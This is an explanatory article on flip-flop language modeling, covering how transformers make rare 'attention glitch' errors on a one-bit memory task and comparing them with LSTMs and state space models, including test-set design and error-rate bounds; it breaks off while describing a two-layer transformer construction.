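# Flip-flop languages and rare attention errors in transformers

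## The flip-flop task and the background it needs

Flip-flop language modeling is an artificial test of memory for neural networks that process sequences. The network receives a string of instructions to write, ignore or read a single bit (a 0 or a 1), and at every read it has to return the bit that the latest write stored. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* to study a weakness of transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Transformers can handle hard material but occasionally make mistakes on trivial material.

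Here is a short flip-flop string:

`w 1 i 0 i 1 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0`

Its fourteen symbols form seven pairs, each an instruction followed by a bit. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read). The first pair, `w 1`, stores a 1 in memory. The next two, `i 0` and `i 1`, leave memory unchanged, so the symbol after the first `r` must be 1. Then `w 0` replaces the 1 with a 0, and `i 1` changes nothing, so the only correct symbol after the final `r` is 0.

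Changing that last 0 to a 1 would make the string illegal. The 1 is a plausible mistake, though, because a 1 comes right before the `r` and memory held a 1 until the second write. Liu and colleagues give `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` as an illegal string, in which the read returns the value from the first write instead of the second. Every legal string starts with a write, so memory is never empty at a read, and ends with a read.

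### The machine behind the strings

The flip-flop automaton is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, and three possible inputs: "write 0" (σ₀), "write 1" (σ₁) and "do nothing" (⊥). If q is the current state, the next state δ is

δ(q, σ₀) = 0, δ(q, σ₁) = 1, δ(q, ⊥) = q.

`r` counts as "do nothing", just as `i` does, because reading a bit doesn't change it. The example string becomes write 1, nothing, nothing, nothing, write 0, nothing, nothing, and the machine passes through the states 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The name "flip-flop" comes from an electronic circuit that stores one bit, which Eccles and Jordan described in a 1918 British patent.

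A machine that reads the string one symbol at a time needs four states, since the instruction and its bit arrive separately. It has to keep track of the stored bit and whether the next bit will replace it.

To train a network on this, one needs a great many strings and a rule for producing them. Liu and colleagues define a distribution FFL(T, **p**), where T is the number of symbols and **p** = (p_w, p_r, p_i) holds the probabilities of write, read and ignore. It has three sampling rules:

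1. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read.
2. Every other instruction is an independent random draw, with probabilities p_w, p_r and p_i.
3. The bit after each write or ignore is a fair coin flip.

The string before a read determines the bit that follows it. In the main experiments T is 512, which makes 256 pairs, and writes and reads are equally likely. The distribution then depends only on p, the probability that a free instruction is an ignore, and is called FFL(p). The networks train on FFL(0.8), so 80 percent of free instructions are ignores, 10 percent are writes and 10 percent are reads.

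A network with no real memory can still do better than chance on this task by copying the last bit it saw. In FFL(0.8), about one read in five comes directly after a write or another read, where the last bit is the right one. The other four come after an ignore, where the copied bit is right half the time. Copying therefore gets about 60 percent of reads right, so even a score well above one half is weak evidence that a network has learned to remember anything.

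### Tokens, and which of them to score

A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in, usually a word or part of a word. In a flip-flop string, each of the five symbols w, r, i, 0 and 1 is a token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

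Most tokens in a flip-flop string are random, so a model cannot predict them with certainty. In FFL(0.8), the best prediction after a bit is 80 percent ignore, 10 percent write and 10 percent read. After `w` or `i`, it is an even split between 0 and 1. The model needs memory only to predict the bit after `r`, and a 512-token string contains about 26 reads.

This leaves two ways to train and score a model. In the mode Liu and colleagues call generative, the model predicts every token, as it would with ordinary text. In the deterministic mode, only the bit after each read counts. They report results for the deterministic mode because the random tokens have nothing to do with memory. They found similar failures in the generative mode, which is closer to how real language models are trained, though training was slightly slower. The choice of mode therefore doesn't seem to drive the result. Zhou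 (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, also trains only on the bits after reads.

*mGRADE* (2025), a paper on lightweight recurrent networks, defines the target as the set of symbols that could legally come next, so a model can be scored at every position without being penalized for failing to guess random symbols. After a bit the set is {w, r, i}, after `w` or `i` it is {0, 1}, and after `r` it contains a single bit. Again, only the last case needs memory.

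Giving the instruction and the bit separate tokens makes the task a little harder, because the model must learn that a `w` and the bit next to it belong together. But the strings then have the same form as normal language-model training data, and the vocabulary grows more slowly for larger memories. With n possible values instead of two, n + 3 tokens are enough, whereas a separate token for each instruction-value pair would take 3n.

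### How a transformer retrieves something

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Self-attention is the step in which information moves between positions. In the account Jurafsky and Martin give, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position doing the retrieving. The network compares it with the keys of earlier positions (and its own), and the values hold the content available for copying. For position i and a position j no later than i:

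score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k

α(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m)), with m running over all positions up to i

output(i) = Σ_j α(i, j) v_j

q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores to a manageable size. The middle line is the softmax, which converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With four positions and scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first position gets roughly 95 percent of the weight and the others get a little under 2 percent each. No weight is exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive.

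This is soft attention, in which the output blends all the items, though one may dominate. Hard attention would put all the weight on one position, which suits a flip-flop read because exactly one earlier bit matters. A real transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, then passes each position's result through a small feedforward network. Two layers with one head each are enough in principle to solve the flip-flop task.

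The formulas above do not depend on token order. If the vectors encode only each token's identity, shuffling the earlier positions leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A single attention layer would then give the same answer for "write 0, write 1" as for "write 1, write 0", so it could not tell which write came last. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, which signals where a token is or how far away it is. Some schemes add a position-dependent vector to each token's vector, either from a fixed formula or learned in training. Others change the attention scores. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi lowers a score in proportion to distance. Even without any of these, a transformer can learn some information about position, because each position has access only to the ones before it. Liu and colleagues include such models in their experiments.

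At a read, the attention score for each earlier token must depend on both whether the token belongs to a write and how late it appears in the sequence.

### How a recurrent network carries a state forward

Recurrent networks are an older design, and they treat the past quite differently. They take in one token at a time and keep a running vector, the hidden state h. Jurafsky and Martin write the simplest version as

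h_t = g(U h_{t−1} + W x_t),

where x_t is the current input, U and W are learned matrices and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a variant with gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to admit. For a flip-flop string the right gate settings are easy to describe: admit the bit after a `w`, and otherwise keep what is there.

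A recurrent network updates its state in the same way as the automaton, computing each new state from only the old state and the current input. When a read arrives, an LSTM already has the bit in its state. A transformer keeps all past tokens and has to pick the right one at each read.

In return, the transformer needs fewer sequential steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), describes this trade. A recurrent network needs one step per token, while a transformer needs only one per layer, which can mean six steps for a context of thousands of tokens, so it runs far better on parallel hardware. Recurrent networks don't have perfect memory either, since a state they update at every token can decay over very long distances.

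### Why one bit

A network could fail a long arithmetic problem for many reasons. The flip-flop task has fewer possible causes of failure because it requires remembering only a single bit, and attention is designed to fetch an item from far back in a sequence. A failure on this task is therefore hard to attribute to the difficulty of the problem.

The flip-flop is also the smallest memory whose writes can't be undone and whose final state depends on the order of the writes. After `w 0`, nothing in the state shows what was there before. Writing 0 and then 1 leaves a 1, while the reverse order leaves a 0. Any sequence of operations has the same effect as its last write, or no effect if it contains no write. In algebra, the three operations form a monoid, a set with an associative way to combine its members and a member that does nothing. No smaller monoid is both non-invertible and order-dependent.

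A parity counter also stores one bit, but flips it on command instead of overwriting it. Flips can be undone, and their order doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues showed in the 2022 paper that one transformer layer can compute parity by spreading its attention evenly, adding up the flips and checking whether the total is odd. This attention pattern is the same for every input. A fixed pattern like this doesn't work for flip-flop strings, because the position of the last write changes from string to string.

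The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows that every finite automaton can be broken down into a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups (such as counters), roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. Automata that involve no groups need only flip-flops. The theorem shows that these constructions exist, but a network must still learn the components and how to connect them during training.

In programming terms, the flip-flop is a variable that changes value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how their variables change. Overwriting a variable with a new value (`x = 4`, later `x = 2`) is harder than keeping a constant, and easier than updates that use the old value (`x = x + 5`) or swap two variables. Zhou's version adds an "undo" instruction that restores the bit from before the latest write, so a model must keep a history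 of writes instead of a single bit.

The plain version of the task also appears in everyday text. Liu and colleagues give a story in which Alice turns a light off, Bob eats an apple and then a banana, Alice turns the light on, and Bob eats some more. The reader then has to say whether the light is on. Alice's actions are the writes, and Bob's should be ignored.

### Attention glitches and closed-domain hallucination

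On the flip-flop task, an attention glitch is a trained transformer's wrong answer to a read. Liu and colleagues coined the term after finding that transformers with essentially perfect scores on their training distribution made scattered errors when tested on data where rare kinds of string were common, while a small LSTM made none. They also define it more broadly as the failure of a trained attention-based network to perform a "hard retrieval" perfectly, where hard retrieval means fetching one exact item by an exact criterion.

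For a language model working on ordinary text, that definition doesn't specify what the item is, by what criterion the model should select it, what the right answer is, or whether to look for the failure in the whole network or in a single attention head. Flip-flop strings settle the first three questions. The item is a bit, the criterion is "most recent write", and the automaton gives the right answer. The term can still mislead, because a wrong read counts as a glitch whether the attention weights favored the wrong token or another part of the network caused the error despite a correct lookup.

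The broader interest is in hallucination, where language models produce fluent but false text. A closed-domain hallucination contradicts the text the model was given or adds information that isn't in it, regardless of what is true in the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model given a report that a company missed analysts' expectations, which writes that the company exceeded them. An open-domain hallucination involves no such text, so identifying it takes outside knowledge. For example, a model might say that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.

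*HAD* (2025), a detailed taxonomy of hallucinations, separates output that contradicts the input from output that adds unsupported information. Flip-flop errors can only be contradictions, because the answer is always 0 or 1 and the string determines which. *HAD* attributes many contradictions to a model failing to recall, or misunderstanding, what the input contains, and flip-flop strings test for the failure to recall. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that glitches inside large language models cause some of the models' closed-domain hallucinations.

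## Building the test and measuring rare errors

A glitch rate is the share of reads that a trained network answers wrongly on a given set of test strings. These rates are often well below 1 percent, so measuring them takes large test sets and many trained networks. The measured rate also depends heavily on which strings are in the test set.

### Training runs and test sets

Liu and colleagues train each network on fresh strings from FFL(0.8). Each run has 10,000 training steps with 16 strings per step, for a total of 160,000 strings, or about 82 million tokens. Their baseline transformer has 6 layers and 19 million weights. One run takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so it is practical to repeat the run hundreds of times.

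They then test every network on the same three sets of strings, none of which it saw in training:

| Test set | Distribution | Strings | Reads | Reads per string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FFL(0.8) | 1,000 | 26,508 | about 26 |
| Sparse | FFL(0.98) | 100,000 | 353,875 | about 3.5 |
| Dense | FFL(0.1) | 3,000 | 345,781 | about 115 |

The last column follows from the sampling rules. A string has 254 free instructions and always ends with a read, so a sparse string has on average 1 + 254 × 0.01, or about 3.5, reads. Sparse strings contain so few reads that it takes 33 times as many of them to match the dense set. (In the body of the paper Liu and colleagues give the sparse set as more than 300,000 sequences. That looks like a slip for reads, since the appendix gives 100,000 sequences and the arithmetic agrees with it.)

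The ordinary set follows the training distribution. The sparse and dense sets measure extrapolation, meaning accuracy on strings that could occur in training but almost never do. A training string averages about 26 writes, with a standard deviation of about 5, while a dense string has about 115. A typical sparse string has three or four, and only about one training string in 100 million has four or fewer.

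Liu and colleagues have published their data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The dataset contains 16 million training strings, 16,000 ordinary test strings, 160,000 sparse ones and 4,000 dense ones. Taking the right number of strings from the start of each file gives exactly the data in the paper.

### Why the ordinary set misses the errors

When a read comes after at least 101 other instructions in FFL(0.8), each of the previous 100 has a 90 percent chance of not being a write, so the chance that none of them is a write is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. In FFL(0.98), that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

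A full training run contains about 4.2 million reads. About 2.6 million of them come late enough in their string to follow such a long gap, but only 0.003 percent of those, about 70 reads, do. The ordinary test set should contain 0.4 of these reads on average, so it most likely has none. The sparse set has about 93,000.

The hardest reads are even rarer than this suggests. Every string includes the correct answers to its earlier reads, so a network can also get the stored bit by copying the answer to the last read. It needs to look back 100 instructions only if all 100 were ignores. The chance of that in FFL(0.8) is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion, so a whole training run will almost certainly contain no such read. In FFL(0.98) the chance is about 13 percent, which gives roughly 34,000 such reads in the sparse set.

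A transformer could get every one of these reads wrong and still score 100 percent on the ordinary set. Except in a few runs that never learned the task properly, the final errors on that set are exactly zero, so Liu and colleagues leave those errors out of their main results.

### Many runs, and the spread between them

Two networks with the same design and the same kind of training data can have very different glitch rates on the sparse and dense sets. Liu and colleagues therefore train replicates, which are runs that differ only in their random seed. They train 500 for the baseline and at least 25 for each variation, and plot 10,625 transformers in total. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training strings. When they vary these two separately in a five-by-five grid, both affect the outcome.

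For each group of runs, they plot the lowest error, the 25th percentile and the highest error on a logarithmic scale, and mark the runs that made no errors. The mean would hide how errors are spread across runs. If 24 runs out of 25 are perfect and one gets 10 percent of reads wrong, the mean error is 0.4 percent, the same as if every run got 0.4 percent of reads wrong. Training several networks and discarding the bad ones can produce a reliable network in the first case but not in the second.

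A real example comes from *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which tests several types of transformer with four seeds each. On dense strings, one type averages 41 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 47. Since scores can only run from 0 to 100, two seeds must have got almost no strings right and the other two more than half, so no seed scored near 41.

The error on sparse strings also rises and falls within a single run, even after the ordinary error has settled at zero. Liu and colleagues check it every 100 training steps, using only the first 1 percent of the sparse set, about 3,500 reads, which are enough to show instability but too few to measure a small error rate.

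### What zero errors means

A network that answers all 353,875 reads in the sparse set correctly could still have a true error rate slightly above zero on sparse strings. If the rate is ε and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n reads is (1 − ε)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the ε at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is very close to 3/n. This bound is about 0.0008 percent for the sparse set, or one error in 118,000 reads, and about 0.011 percent for the ordinary set.

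Reads in the same string aren't independent, because they often depend on the same write and may fail together. Counting strings instead of reads gives a more cautious bound. With no errors in 100,000 sparse strings, at most about 0.003 percent of such strings contain a wrong read. The dense set has only 3,000 strings, so the same method gives a bound of 0.1 percent.

These bounds hold only for strings from the distribution in question. In FFL(0.98), for instance, the ignored bits are fair coin flips, so in nearly every string some of them agree with the stored bit. A string in which all of the roughly 250 ignored bits have the opposite value would be a harder test of whether the network ignores them. The chance of drawing one is about 1 in 10^75, so anyone who wanted to run that test would have to write the strings deliberately.

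### The worst-case standard

Liu and colleagues count any network with less than 100 percent accuracy as making reasoning errors. They call this an "L∞" objective, after the norm that measures a set of errors by the largest one. Most benchmarks use an average instead.

They give two reasons for measuring rare errors. First, the eventual aim is to eliminate hallucinations, not just make them rare. Second, small errors multiply when the lookup is one part of a larger computation. A computation that needs 1,000 correct lookups, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, comes out right only about 37 percent of the time. Adding two long numbers column by column is an example of such a computation, because the carry behaves like a flip-flop. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, a column that adds up to 8 or less sets it to 0, and a column that adds up to 9 leaves it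 unchanged.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nothing later in the computation corrects them. A network that does the same lookup in several places might still get the right answer when one lookup fails. The calculation is therefore a reason to worry about small error rates, but it doesn't predict how often a large model will fail.

In a 2025 talk, Liu asked whether the standard has to be this strict. She quoted Alan Turing's 1947 remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and added that caution still makes sense where safety or robustness is a priority. The objection seems stronger for a whole language model than for this task. Remembering one bit takes no intelligence, and a small LSTM makes no errors on the same test sets, so it is fair to expect perfection here. Nobody has a perfect alternative to compare with for open-ended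 text, and the size of the error rate matters more there than whether it is exactly zero.

The worst-case standard is also less absolute in practice than it sounds, because nobody can test every string. Liu and colleagues still measure an average over random strings, drawn from distributions where difficult cases are common. "Worst case" refers to the requirement that a model make no observed errors.

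### Counting reads or counting strings

Liu and colleagues measure the share of reads that are wrong. Opper and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a string as right only if the whole output is right. The two measures agree at 100 percent accuracy but can differ widely below that.

Suppose a network gets 0.1 percent of reads wrong, with errors independent of each other. A sparse string has about 3.5 reads, so about 0.35 percent of sparse strings contain an error. A dense string has about 115 reads, so about 11 percent of dense strings contain an error (1 − 0.999^115). The error rate per string is about thirty times higher for dense strings, even though the error rate per read is the same.

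Scoring whole strings instead of individual reads can even reverse a ranking. Opper and colleagues report that transformers with no position encoding get 0.15 percent of dense strings right, and transformers with RoPE get 73 percent of sparse strings right. If errors are independent and every read in a string counts, these scores correspond to about 94 percent of reads right in the first case and about 91 percent in the second. Errors that cluster in a few strings would change these estimates, and the published scores don't measure how much they cluster.

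Opper and colleagues also train on about 1.28 million strings, eight times as many as in the baseline runs of Liu and colleagues. A difference between the two papers' results could come from the longer training as well as from the networks.

### "Solved" at 90 percent

Most later work is less strict. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 network designs on 16 small tasks, including flip-flop, and counts a task as solved when accuracy reaches 90 percent. For most of the tasks, a test example counts as right only if every scored position in it is right. Flip-flop is one of three exceptions, where accuracy is averaged over individual positions, so a network solves it by getting 90 percent of reads right. The flip-flop test uses 3,000 strings of 111 tokens each, in the same format as the training data, and has no sparse or dense set.

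A network with a very short memory can pass a 90 percent accuracy threshold. For example, a network might see only the last eight instructions, use the latest write or read among them, and guess if all eight are ignores. On FFL(0.8), eight ignores in a row have a probability of 0.8^8, about 17 percent, and half of the guesses are right, so this network gets about 92 percent of reads right and passes. On the sparse set it would get about 57 percent.

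The 90 percent rule is still a reasonable choice for *Tasklets*, whose purpose is to compare many designs quickly and with little compute, on networks with under a quarter of a million weights. The rule can show that a design has trouble with the task, but it cannot detect attention glitches, because a network that gets one read in a thousand wrong still passes easily.

### Checking a flip-flop score

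Scores from different papers are comparable only if four things match.

1. The metric and its pass mark. Yuxuan Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, counts a run as successful if its error is at most 1 percent. On dense strings, a 1 percent error per read would spoil about 69 percent of strings. Zhou tests Mamba-2, a modern relative of recurrent networks, and gets 96.25 percent with one layer and 99.05 percent with two on strings unlike the training data. He takes this as adequate for a baseline, since his interest is in the harder "undo" version of the task. Under the worst-case standard, both networks fail.

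2. The test distribution and its size. A score on strings like the training strings says very little about rare errors. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* offers a middle case. That 2024 study reuses the public flip-flop data and tests a small Mamba network on ordinary and sparse strings, but no dense ones, with about 1,000 strings from each set at every evaluation. A thousand sparse strings hold about 3,500 reads, so a perfect score bounds the error rate at only about 0.08 percent, a hundred times looser than the full sparse set allows.

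3. The number of seeds. The same calculation that bounds the error rate for reads also works for runs. If four seeds out of four are perfect, as many as 53 percent of seeds could still fail, at 95 percent confidence. For 15 out of 15, the number in Yuxuan Liu's tests, the figure is 18 percent, and for 100 out of 100 it is 3 percent. Zuhri and colleagues use a single seed and report the best of three learning rates, so their scores carry no information about the spread. A confidence interval from one network's test reads is no substitute. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a study of a different retrieval task, reports both, because the interval measures certainty about one trained network and the spread shows whether a difference would survive retraining.

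4. Which tokens count. If a score covered every token in FFL(0.8), including the random ones, a perfect network would guess about 67.5 percent of tokens correctly. A network that answered reads by coin flip would get 65 percent, so the whole difference between perfect memory and none would be 2.5 points. The chance level can also differ from the expected 50 percent. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) has a setup in which the network chooses among seven tokens, so it can answer a read with something that isn't a bit at all and score below a coin flip. It also matters what the network sees. Zuhri and colleagues leave the answers to earlier reads out of the input, which means that their networks can't copy the last answer and must go back to the write itself.

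## How transformers and recurrent networks score

### The baseline transformer

The baseline transformer that Liu and colleagues use has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each and represents every token by 512 numbers. All 500 replicates score 100 percent on the ordinary test set, but they make errors on the sparse and dense sets at rates that differ widely from run to run. Some runs do well on the rare strings, but you can't use the ordinary score to identify them.

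Liu and colleagues trained 25 networks, combining each of five orderings of training strings with each of five sets of starting weights. Networks that shared the same strings in the same order did not behave alike, nor did networks that shared starting weights, and they could not tell which source of randomness matters more.

Because the error on sparse strings also fluctuates within a single run, one could save copies of the network (checkpoints) during training and keep the one that does best on rare strings. But anyone with rare strings to test on could also train on them.

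The errors don't fit the simplest explanation, a short memory. A network that saw only the last eight instructions would do little better than guessing on sparse strings but would be almost perfect on dense ones, where the chance of eight ignores in a row is one in 100 million. The transformers get most sparse reads right and do better than guessing even after very long gaps, but they make mistakes on dense strings, where the answer is usually only an instruction or two back.

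### The LSTM

The LSTM that Liu and colleagues tested has one layer, a hidden state of 128 numbers and 133,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as the transformer. They trained it with the same optimizer settings for 500 steps, or 8,000 strings, a twentieth of what the transformer gets. It made no errors on the rare strings in any of 100 runs. In smaller experiments, LSTMs with up to 4 layers and 8,192 numbers in the hidden state also made none.

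In every run, the LSTM correctly answered all of the roughly 2,700 reads in the sparse test set that follow at least 200 ignores in a row. It can't have learned this from examples of such long gaps, because the longest unbroken sequence of ignores in 8,000 strings from FFL(0.8) is typically about 60. Once it has learned to keep its bit through one ignore, it can repeat the same operation through 200.

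Liu and colleagues add that recurrent networks may still fail at extremely long gaps. Their 512-token strings are too short to test this, since they fit at most 254 ignores between a write and a read. For example, if a network kept 99.9 percent of its state at each token and did nothing to restore it, 60 percent would be left after 510 tokens but less than 1 percent after 5,000.

### Checks on the result

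Liu and colleagues varied the task setup to check whether it caused the transformers' errors. The transformers made similar errors in the generative mode, which scores every token, and in smaller experiments on the bare automaton, where "write 0" is a single symbol, so the network doesn't have to connect an instruction with the bit next to it.

In other experiments, the memory could hold more than two possible values, and in one version each value was a two-bit string. The glitches remained and mostly became more frequent. Transformers of other sizes, from 46,000 to 101 million weights, also usually failed to reach zero error on rare strings.

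Finally, for each wrong answer from one baseline network, they counted the ignores since the last read or write. The errors were spread over many gap lengths. This quick check covered only one network, but it makes it unlikely that a single gap length causes all the errors.

### State space models

An LSTM differs from a transformer in many ways, so its perfect score doesn't prove that recurrence is the reason. Liu and colleagues don't claim that recurrence is the only route to a perfect score. State space models are a useful second case, because they are recurrent but have a simpler update than an LSTM:

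h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Here h is the state, x_t is the current input, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input determines how much of each entry to keep (A) and what to add (B). A computer can combine these updates before computing the state, so it can process a whole string in parallel, which it can't do with a standard LSTM. Mamba is the best-known network of this kind.

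*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proves that a two-layer state space model can handle flip-flop strings of any length. The construction works like this:

1. The first layer remembers the latest instruction. At a `w`, `r` or `i` it sets A to 0, which erases the old instruction, and stores the new one. At a bit it sets A to 1 and adds nothing.
2. The second layer remembers the stored bit. When a bit arrives and the latest instruction was `w`, it sets A to 0 and stores the new bit. Otherwise it sets A to 1 and keeps the old one.

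All the values stay within fixed limits, so the construction doesn't need more numerical precision as strings get longer.

The proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it. In the same study, though, a small Mamba with one layer, one fewer than the proof uses, reached zero errors on ordinary and sparse strings after about 1,400 training steps, compared with 500 for the LSTM. One layer was probably enough because Mamba also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it and can do the first layer's job. *mGRADE* proves that a single layer combining a convolution with a gated recurrent unit is enough for flip-flops, but its long-range memory experiment uses a different task, selective copying.

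*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* also covers 27 other formal languages, one of which is effectively a flip-flop language. It contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0. The 2s act as ignore instructions, and the 0s and 1s act as writes. On strings of up to 50 symbols, Mamba and the transformers from an earlier study both scored 100 percent. On strings of 51 to 100 symbols, the transformers dropped to 68.7 percent while Mamba stayed at 100.

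This kind of recurrence doesn't help with every kind of memory. The same paper proves that models like Mamba, whose A is never negative, cannot compute parity at arbitrary lengths with finite precision. On a long string of 1s, their state settles toward a fixed value while the parity keeps alternating. A three-layer Mamba scored 91 percent on parity for short strings and 17 percent for longer ones. These models can handle flip-flops and every other finite-state task that doesn't involve counting in cycles, but no others.

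Zhou tested Mamba-2, in which groups of state entries share one rate of decay, and did find errors on the plain flip-flop task. His out-of-distribution strings are longer than the training strings rather than sparser, so his scores aren't directly comparable with the others:

| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 512 tokens, 10,000 steps | Sparse and dense | Errors at widely varying rates, 500 runs | Liu and colleagues |
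| LSTM, 1 layer | 512 tokens, 500 steps | Sparse and dense | No errors, 100 runs | Liu and colleagues |
| Mamba, 1 layer | 512 tokens, about 1,400 steps | Sparse | No errors on about 1,000 strings | *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* |
| Mamba-2, 1 layer | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens | 96.25% of strings right, 1 run | Zhou |
| Mamba-2, 2 layers | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens | 99.05% of strings right, 1 run | Zhou |

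Both Mamba-2 networks scored 100 percent on strings of their training length, so they show a mild version of the transformers' pattern. It's hard to say how typical they are, because each had only one seed.

Zhou's harder task, which adds an "undo" instruction, shows how a network can learn the wrong rule and still score well. The two-layer network got 98.55 percent of strings right at the training length. On strings Zhou built with eleven writes, ten undos in a row, some ignores and a final read, its accuracy fell to 41.10 percent, worse than guessing. His analysis suggests the network often flips the current bit at an undo instead of recalling the earlier one. After `w 1`, `w 0` and one undo, flipping gives the right answer, 1. After `w 0`, `w 0` and one undo, it also gives 1, but the right answer is 0. Undos were rare in training and seldom came in long runs, so the shortcut usually worked.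 Zhou didn't test a transformer, so the result doesn't show that state space models are worse at this than transformers.

### Drift in the stored value

In Mamba, the input alone determines the matrix that multiplies the old state and the constant added to it, so the update is called affine. In an LSTM, the gates depend on both the input and the state. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, argue that this difference determines whether a network can correct small errors in its state.

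Their proof is short. Take any stretch of input that should leave the memory unchanged, such as a run of ignores. Let c₀ and c₁ be the states that represent a stored 0 and a stored 1, and let the effect of the whole stretch be F(h) = Ah + b. Perfect memory requires F(c₀) = c₀ and F(c₁) = c₁. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀.

So A has no effect along the line between the two states. If a small error δ pushes the state from c₀ toward c₁, then F(c₀ + δ) = c₀ + δ, and the error remains at the end of the stretch. An affine network could shrink such errors only by also pulling c₀ and c₁ closer together.

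A nonlinear update can do better. Suppose the state is a single number h that becomes tanh(2h) at each step. It has two stable values, about +0.96 and −0.96. Each step shrinks a small displacement from either value to about a sixth of its size, but the distance between the two values stays the same.

An affine network may fail only after many tokens. If every token adds a small error in the same direction, the memory stays readable until the total error reaches about half the distance between the two states. With an error of 0.1 percent of the full distance per token, this would take 500 tokens, about the length of a whole flip-flop string in the main experiments.

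Chung and colleagues mainly tested networks on parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged. They didn't test flip-flops. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and measured the longest sequence, up to 1,000, on which accuracy was at least 90 percent. Two networks with state-dependent updates reached 1,000 on all three tasks with every seed. Of eleven affine designs, seven reached 1,000 on parity in their best configuration, but only one did on the three objects and none did on counting modulo 6. When the researchers added noise to the hidden state, the state-dependent networks shrank the noise by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. A transformer reached the training length on parity and counting modulo 6 but no further, and it never learned to track the three objects.

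Flip-flops should be easier for affine networks than these three tasks, in which a later input can undo any earlier one, so no input erases old errors. In a flip-flop, a write erases them because the new state depends only on the new bit. Drift can therefore build up only between writes, and it should matter most on sparse strings with very long gaps. Mamba's clean score on 512-token sparse strings is compatible with this if its drift is slow. Drift could also have caused the Mamba-2 errors, but it has little time to build up in strings of at most 100 tokens, and the short training strings or an unlucky seed might explain the errors just as well.

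### How much data each design needs

The LSTM may also succeed because recurrent networks need less data than transformers to learn a reusable rule. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, call this tendency an induction bias, after mathematical induction. A recurrent network can apply the same update at every step, whereas a transformer, which has access to the whole sequence so far, can learn a separate method for each sequence length.

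They also didn't test flip-flops. Their tasks were adding numbers modulo m, which includes parity when m is 2, and combining rearrangements of five objects. For each network and setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs solved the task on new examples of the same kind. This took more than 200,000 training runs.

The results depend heavily on what the network has to output:

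- **Only the final answer.** For parity on strings of up to 10 bits, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples and a one-layer LSTM needed 21. On strings of up to 20 bits the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer didn't learn the task with any amount of data they tried.
- **The running total after each input.** For parity on strings of up to 30 bits, the transformer needed about 11,700 examples and the LSTM needed 2.
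- **All the running totals, written out after the whole input.** Here the transformer did better. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers it needed about 1,700 examples, and the LSTM needed about 68,000, probably because it had to hold the whole input in its state first.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the data needed to train one network on all lengths with the total needed to train a separate network for each length. If a network reuses what it learns, training one network on all lengths should take much less data. This was true for LSTMs, except when they had to write out the totals at the end. Transformers needed about the same amount or more, and in one setting a single transformer needed more than three times as much data as the separate ones combined.

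A flip-flop network answers at each read, so its task is closest to the running-total format, in which recurrent networks needed the least data. That fits with the LSTM learning the task from 8,000 strings. If a transformer handles gaps of 5 and gaps of 20 in partly separate ways, what it has learned may not carry over to a gap of 200, which could explain the transformers' errors on sparse strings. The errors on dense strings are harder to explain this way, because short gaps are common in training. Dense strings are unusual in how many writes they contain, from which the transformer must pick out the latest.

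## The two-layer solution and how softmax attention blurs it

Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one head each are enough for a transformer to answer every read correctly, so an inability to express the right rule can't explain the transformers' errors. Their proof shows how to set the weights, and the resulting network needs only seven numbers per token, compared with 512 in their baseline.

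### The construction, step by step

Layer one works out which bits belong to writes. Each position can attend to itself or to any earlier position j, with a score proportional to

j + 1.5 if the token at j is `w`, and j otherwise.

Without the bonus of 1.5, every position would attend to itself, because that is the latest position available. The bonus makes a `w` one place back score half a point more than the current position, while a `w` two places back still scores half a point less. So the bit after a `w` attends to that `w`, and every other token attends to itself. The layer then adds a mark to every `w` and to the bit after it.

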